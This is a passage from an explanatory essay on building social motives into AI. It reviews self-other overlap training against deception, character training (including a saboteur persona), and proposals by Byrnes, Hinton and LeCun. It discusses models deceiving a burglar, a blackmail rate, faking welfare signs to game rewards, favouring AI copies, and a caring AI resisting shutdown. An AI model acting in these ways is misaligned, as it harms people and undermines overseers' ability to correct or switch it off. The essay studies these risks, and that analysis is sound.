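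The method gives a model pairs of prompts that differ only in whom they are about. In one, the model plans to steal an item and has to recommend a room to itself. In the other, a burglar called Bob plans to steal it and the model has to recommend a room to him. Training then adjusts the model to reduce the difference between its internal activity on the two prompts.

Carauleanu and colleagues tested the models in a story where both the model and Bob want to steal an expensive object, and Bob asks which room it is in. They counted an answer as deceptive if it sent Bob to the room with the cheap object. The table gives the percentage of deceptive answers. The last column is for a different story, about a treasure hunt.

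| Model | Before training | Asked to be honest | After training | Treasure hunt, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.3% | 99.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 100% | 9.4% | 0% |
| CalmeRys 78B | 100% | 100% | 2.7% | 0% |

Before training, all three models had deceived Bob in nearly every treasure hunt, so the effect carried over completely in the two larger models and hardly at all in the smallest. The larger models' scores on a general test of ability fell by about 5%. The models could still tell Bob's point of view from their own, although CalmeRys's accuracy fell from 100% to 95%.

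The training clearly changed the models' answers, but it is less clear that it made them care about Bob. A model choosing a room for itself would name the one with the expensive object. If it processes Bob's request the same way, it will name the same room whether or not it wants Bob to do well. Many people would also think it is right to mislead a burglar.

The evidence that overlap caused the change is mixed as well. Carauleanu and colleagues first measured overlap across the whole model in Gemma and found no change. They found an increase only when they looked at a different set of layers. A better test would be whether the trained models help someone when doing so sets back their own goals and honesty isn't at issue.

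### Giving a language model a character

AI companies already try to give their models good characters. Anthropic, for example, trains for traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness. Companies have not published their full methods, but in *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) built a public version. They used it to give three small open models eleven personas. The "loving" persona had a deep love for all living beings, and the "flourishing" persona put the good of humanity above everything else. A third persona was a saboteur that disguised harmful advice as help.

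The researchers first wrote about ten first-person statements for each persona. A larger model played the persona by following the statements, and the small model learned to prefer the larger model's answers to its own. The small model then wrote about its own character and held conversations with itself, which produced 12,000 texts for a final round of training meant to fill in details the statements left out.

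Maiya and colleagues tested which traits a model prefers by making it choose between them, because asking a model whether it is kind isn't very informative. They told it to adopt one of two traits, such as "pedantic" or "supportive", and answer an ordinary question without naming its choice. A judge model then guessed which trait it had chosen. From 25,000 such answers, they ranked about 150 traits by how strongly the model preferred them, much as chess ratings rank players by their results.

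Both the loving and the flourishing personas made models less inclined to be arrogant. The flourishing persona also made them emphasize ethics more and flattery less, while the loving persona made them gentler and more contemplative. Training on the same persona made the three models more alike, raising the average correlation between their trait rankings from 0.44 to 0.87. Maiya and colleagues report little or no loss of general ability, and found that hostile prompts dislodged the new characters less easily than characters set only by instructions.

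One weakness is that the judge was the same model that had played the personas during training, so it might have been especially good at recognising its own idea of kindness. Maiya and colleagues also say that character training mainly changes how a model answers. When a user asked where to buy steroids, the original model and the caring one both declined, but the caring one gently suggested healthier approaches. Their trait rankings don't show what the caring model would do as an agent with access to someone's email.

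Anthropic's results suggest that similar training can affect actions, since training Claude on stories about well-behaved AIs and documents about its values reduced its blackmail rate. This is encouraging, and character training may well produce a social motive, but the experiments so far can't distinguish caring about people for their own sake from consistently playing a role. The same method can also make a model malicious, as it did with the saboteur persona.

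### Byrnes's "ruthless sociopath"

Steven Byrnes thinks future AI might have to get its social motives in a different way. He studies a hypothetical "brain-like" AI, which would learn a model of the world from scratch, use it to make plans, and learn what to want from a reward function written by programmers. He expects it to be a "ruthless sociopath" by default. If programmers reward it for making money, for instance, it will come to care about people only insofar as they help or hinder that goal.

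He thinks people usually avoid this because evolution gave them social rewards, and that language models avoid it to the extent that they imitate people. His argument therefore applies most directly to a kind of AI that nobody is known to have built. How far it applies to language models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning depends on how much they still imitate people after that training.

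People's social feelings respond to ideas that genes could not specify. For example, a teenager is thrilled to hear from one friend that another finds her attractive. Her brain learned its concepts of these friends during her lifetime and stored them in a pattern of connections unique to her. Byrnes asks how an inborn circuit can find the right concepts among millions of unlabeled ones.

He suggests that the brain starts with crude detectors for faces, voices, ways of moving and gentle touch. As the brain learns about the world, the thought of a person comes to trigger the same signal as these detectors. The brain also learns what its own pain feels like, and thinking about somebody else's pain briefly reactivates part of that feeling. An inborn circuit that receives both signals together can produce an unpleasant feeling about the other person's pain without understanding the situation.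 Yoshida and Man's possessor does something similar but much simpler when it uses its own expressions to interpret its partner's.

Byrnes thinks this mechanism produces two important rewards. Sympathy reward makes it pleasant to think that somebody else feels good. Approval reward makes it pleasant to think that somebody else feels good *about you*. He traces pride, respect for social norms and the desire for status to approval reward. The same circuit can work in reverse towards enemies, making their suffering pleasant, and he would probably leave this part out of an AI. He also sees no use for loneliness, love or play in an AI, so one built this way might care about people without missing them.

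In notes from July 2026, he considers what would happen if programmers put the two rewards into a powerful AI. With sympathy alone, it might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin, because this would make them feel good. He hopes that approval reward would prevent this by making the AI proud of respecting people's wishes.

But pride may depend on a fear of being caught. Byrnes says that when he is tempted to lie, he imagines someone finding out and feels ashamed. A machine far more capable than people could be certain that nobody would find out. However, people also care how a fictional hero would judge them, and they have nothing to gain from deceiving someone who doesn't exist. He concludes that some kinds of pride can persist despite a large difference in power, but that designers wouldn't get them automatically.

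His preferred plan is an AI with the temperament of a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd". It would enjoy resolving its own confusion, and so come to admire honesty in others and take pride in its own. People would then ask it how to protect the world from dangerous AI. He prefers this to rewarding an AI for a particular person's approval, because seeming honest is probably easier to learn than being honest. But he expects even this plan to fail, and favours it only because the alternatives he can think of look worse.

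Several parts of the programme are still missing. Nobody has a detailed enough model of human emotions to copy, and programmers would have to find the matching concepts inside a trained AI. They would also have to decide how long to keep correcting it. If they keep rewarding it for what their detectors classify as honest, it may learn to satisfy the detectors without being honest. If they stop, its feelings may not fit the new situations it meets as it learns more. Byrnes has no solution to this. His notes are most useful as a description of what a designer would need to get right, and they contain no experiments showing that anyone can do it.

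### Mothers and guardrails

At a conference in August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton proposed giving AI something like maternal instincts. He said the only example he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother. He acknowledged that he didn't know how to do this technically.

Comparing an AI's care for people to a mother's care for her baby is partly apt, because a mother often puts her baby's needs ahead of her own comfort and doesn't want to stop caring about the baby. But natural selection produced that concern partly because the baby carries her genes, and an AI shares no genes with people. Maternal care also varies, and in many species mothers abandon weak offspring when food is short.

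The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li disagreed with Hinton's "maternal" framing and called for AI that preserves people's dignity and agency. Her worry is reasonable, since adults don't want to be treated as babies. Hinton could answer that a machine that cared about people in the right way would respect their independence, as good parents do with older children. But the right way to care is difficult to specify, and the word "maternal" doesn't help much with that.

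LeCun responded that Hinton's idea was a simplified version of his own. He wants AI systems that can act only to complete the objectives people give them, within built-in guardrails. The two most general guardrails would be submission to humans and empathy, alongside many simpler ones, such as not running people over. He compares the guardrails to animal instincts.

LeCun had described a possible architecture in 2022. The AI would use a model of the world to predict the results of different plans, then choose the plan with the lowest expected "cost". Part of this cost would come from a module that designers wrote and the AI couldn't change. Another part would come from a critic that learned to predict the first module's future output. LeCun suggested that the first module could make an AI feel good when it interacts with people or sees that they are happy. Unlike Byrnes's proposal, this would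 give the AI a direct motive to seek company.

Byrnes argued in 2023 that such an AI might be kind, but only if somebody worked out what to write in the fixed module. Some of LeCun's other suggestions, such as rewarding the AI for having plenty of energy, would give it reasons to act against people. A reward for seeing happy faces requires a program that recognises happiness, and the AI might find something that scores higher on it than a happy person does. The learned critic could also make mistakes in situations unlike those it was trained on.

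 Making the module unchangeable protects a good rule and a bad one equally.

Designers who make an AI submissive must decide whom it should obey. An AI that submits to everyone will help a thief, and one that submits only to its owner will help the owner rob other people. Empathy could restrain it in both cases, but then the two guardrails conflict and designers must decide which takes priority.

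### Caring about the wrong ones

An AI with a working social motive might direct it at other AIs. Yoshida and Man's possessor can read its partner only because both agents produce expressions in the same way. An AI that used itself as a guide to others would probably understand a copy of itself better than it understood a human, and so respond more readily to the copy's needs.

Large numbers of AI copies could make this worse. Suppose an AI gives each of 8 billion people a weight of 1 and each of a trillion AI copies a weight of 0.01. The copies then have a combined weight of 10 billion, so the AI would sacrifice the interests of all the people if each copy gained as much as each person lost. Whether that would be a mistake depends partly on whether the copies have any welfare, but a designer who wanted to protect people would not have intended it.

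Instincts that respond to simple cues are also easy to exploit. A reed warbler will feed a cuckoo chick several times its size because the chick's rapid begging calls sound like a whole nest of hungry young. An AI with maternal instincts might neglect quiet people for a chatbot that constantly asked for help. Byrnes worries that an AI could spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears, or care as little about humans as humans do about bacteria. He would tune the AI's detectors specifically to people and rely on people's concern for animals to protect animals.

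Loyalty to a group is a related problem. In Hughes and colleagues' formula, an agent compares itself only with the other players, so harm to anyone outside the game doesn't count. A company could build an AI that felt guilty about being better off than its colleagues but had no concern for customers. The language models in the peer-preservation experiments also showed a kind of favouritism towards partners that had worked well with them.

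Care for some can be dangerous to everyone else, as with a mother bear protecting her cubs. Byrnes proposes fixing the AI's attitude so that it treats everybody as a friend. He thinks it could still stand up to bullies, because sympathy for their victims would be reason enough to stop them. But it might have to harm some people to protect others, and sympathy alone doesn't determine how much harm is acceptable.

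### Faking the signs of welfare

An AI can't observe welfare directly, so its reward has to depend on signs such as smiles, words or measurements. Suppose an AI gives a weight of 0.5 to a person's welfare as measured by its sensors. Helping her would raise the reading by 10 and lower the AI's own utility by 3, for a net gain of 2. If a drug or a false report would raise the reading by the same amount but lower the AI's own utility by only 1, the net gain would be 4, so the AI would choose that over helping her.

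Yoshida and Man's 2025 agents could change their partner's expression only by feeding it. A more capable agent might paint a smile on the partner's face. Rewarding each act of helping instead would give an agent a reason to keep its partner hungry so that it could feed it again. Yoshida and Man's reward avoids this because the possessor loses as much when its partner's drive rises as it gains when the drive falls.

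Self-other overlap doesn't rely on measuring anyone's welfare, so it avoids this failure. But training can only increase the overlap that researchers measure, and a model might still distinguish itself from others in processing they don't measure. In character training, the judge scores only text, so a model that merely sounds caring can score as well as one that cares.

If an AI is rewarded for making people smile, better sensors would make smiles harder to fake but wouldn't remove the incentive to fake them. A more promising approach is to make the AI uncertain about what people want, as in the off-switch game, so that it treats a smile as evidence about their welfare. It would then have no reason to fake one, because a fake smile provides no such evidence. This only works if designers can get a trained system to treat its reward as evidence.

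### Care that overrides people's wishes

Even an AI that correctly identified what was good for people might ignore what they wanted. A persona that puts human flourishing above all else could decide that people would flourish more without cigarettes, motorcycles or elections. An AI that treated others exactly like itself might give them what it would want, which is a poor guide to what people want if the AI never gets tired or bored.

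An AI that cares about people still has an instrumental reason to survive, and caring can strengthen that reason. As with the coffee robot, the more a machine would lose by being shut down, the more reason it has to disable its off switch. A robot nurse that cares about its patients counts their suffering as part of that loss. If it believes that ten people will die without it, it has a much stronger reason to stay on than a robot that only wants to deliver coffee.

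LeCun's submission guardrail is meant to address this, since a submissive nurse would let people switch it off. But the guardrail has to outweigh everything the nurse believes is at stake, and a fixed penalty for tampering has the same problem. Designers could instead give obedience absolute priority over welfare, but then the nurse would also obey someone who wanted to hurt the patients.

Byrnes's approval reward is meant as a middle course, in which the AI wants to be the kind of agent that respects people's wishes. He considers whether the AI might satisfy both motives by gradually changing what people wish for. For example, it might never drug anyone against their will but slowly persuade society that being drugged is a good idea. He thinks an AI with enough foresight would notice this pattern and disapprove of it. Whether it would disapprove depends on whether it takes pride in the long-term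 effects of its actions as well as in how it acts in each conversation.

### Whether the motive would last

An AI that can modify itself might remove its concern for others. Bostrom's argument about preserving goals suggests that it usually wouldn't, because an AI that wants people to be well can foresee that it would stop protecting them if it lost that concern. Hinton made a similar point about his AI mothers, saying that most wouldn't want to lose their maternal instinct because they wouldn't want people to die.

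Whether an AI would keep a link between its own drive and its partner's depends on what it wants. When Yoshida and Man's possessor is well fed and its partner is hungry, the possessor's total drive is about 1.55. Feeding the partner reduces this to about 0.08. Cutting the link, if the possessor could do so, would reduce it to 0.05 but leave the partner hungry. The possessor would therefore cut the link if it wanted a low drive, but not if it wanted its partner fed.

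Designers could build concern for others by making other people's suffering uncomfortable for the AI, or by making their welfare its goal. The two kinds of AI might behave identically in training, where neither can alter the link between other people's suffering and its own response. But an AI that could modify itself might remove the discomfort instead of helping, so designers who rely on discomfort should worry more about self-modification. Unfortunately, discomfort is much easier to write into a reward function.

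An AI with several motives might also weaken one for the sake of the others. If the prover cares a little about its colleagues and a great deal about theorems, it could decide that it would prove more if it stopped caring about its colleagues. It would consider what they would lose, but that might not be enough to change its decision. It could also get much the same result without editing itself, by building a second machine that cared only about theorems.

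People can also remove a social motive. Maiya and colleagues gave the same models a loving character and a malicious one, and published the code and training data for both. Anyone with a copy of an openly released model could use such methods to replace its character, regardless of the model's preferences.
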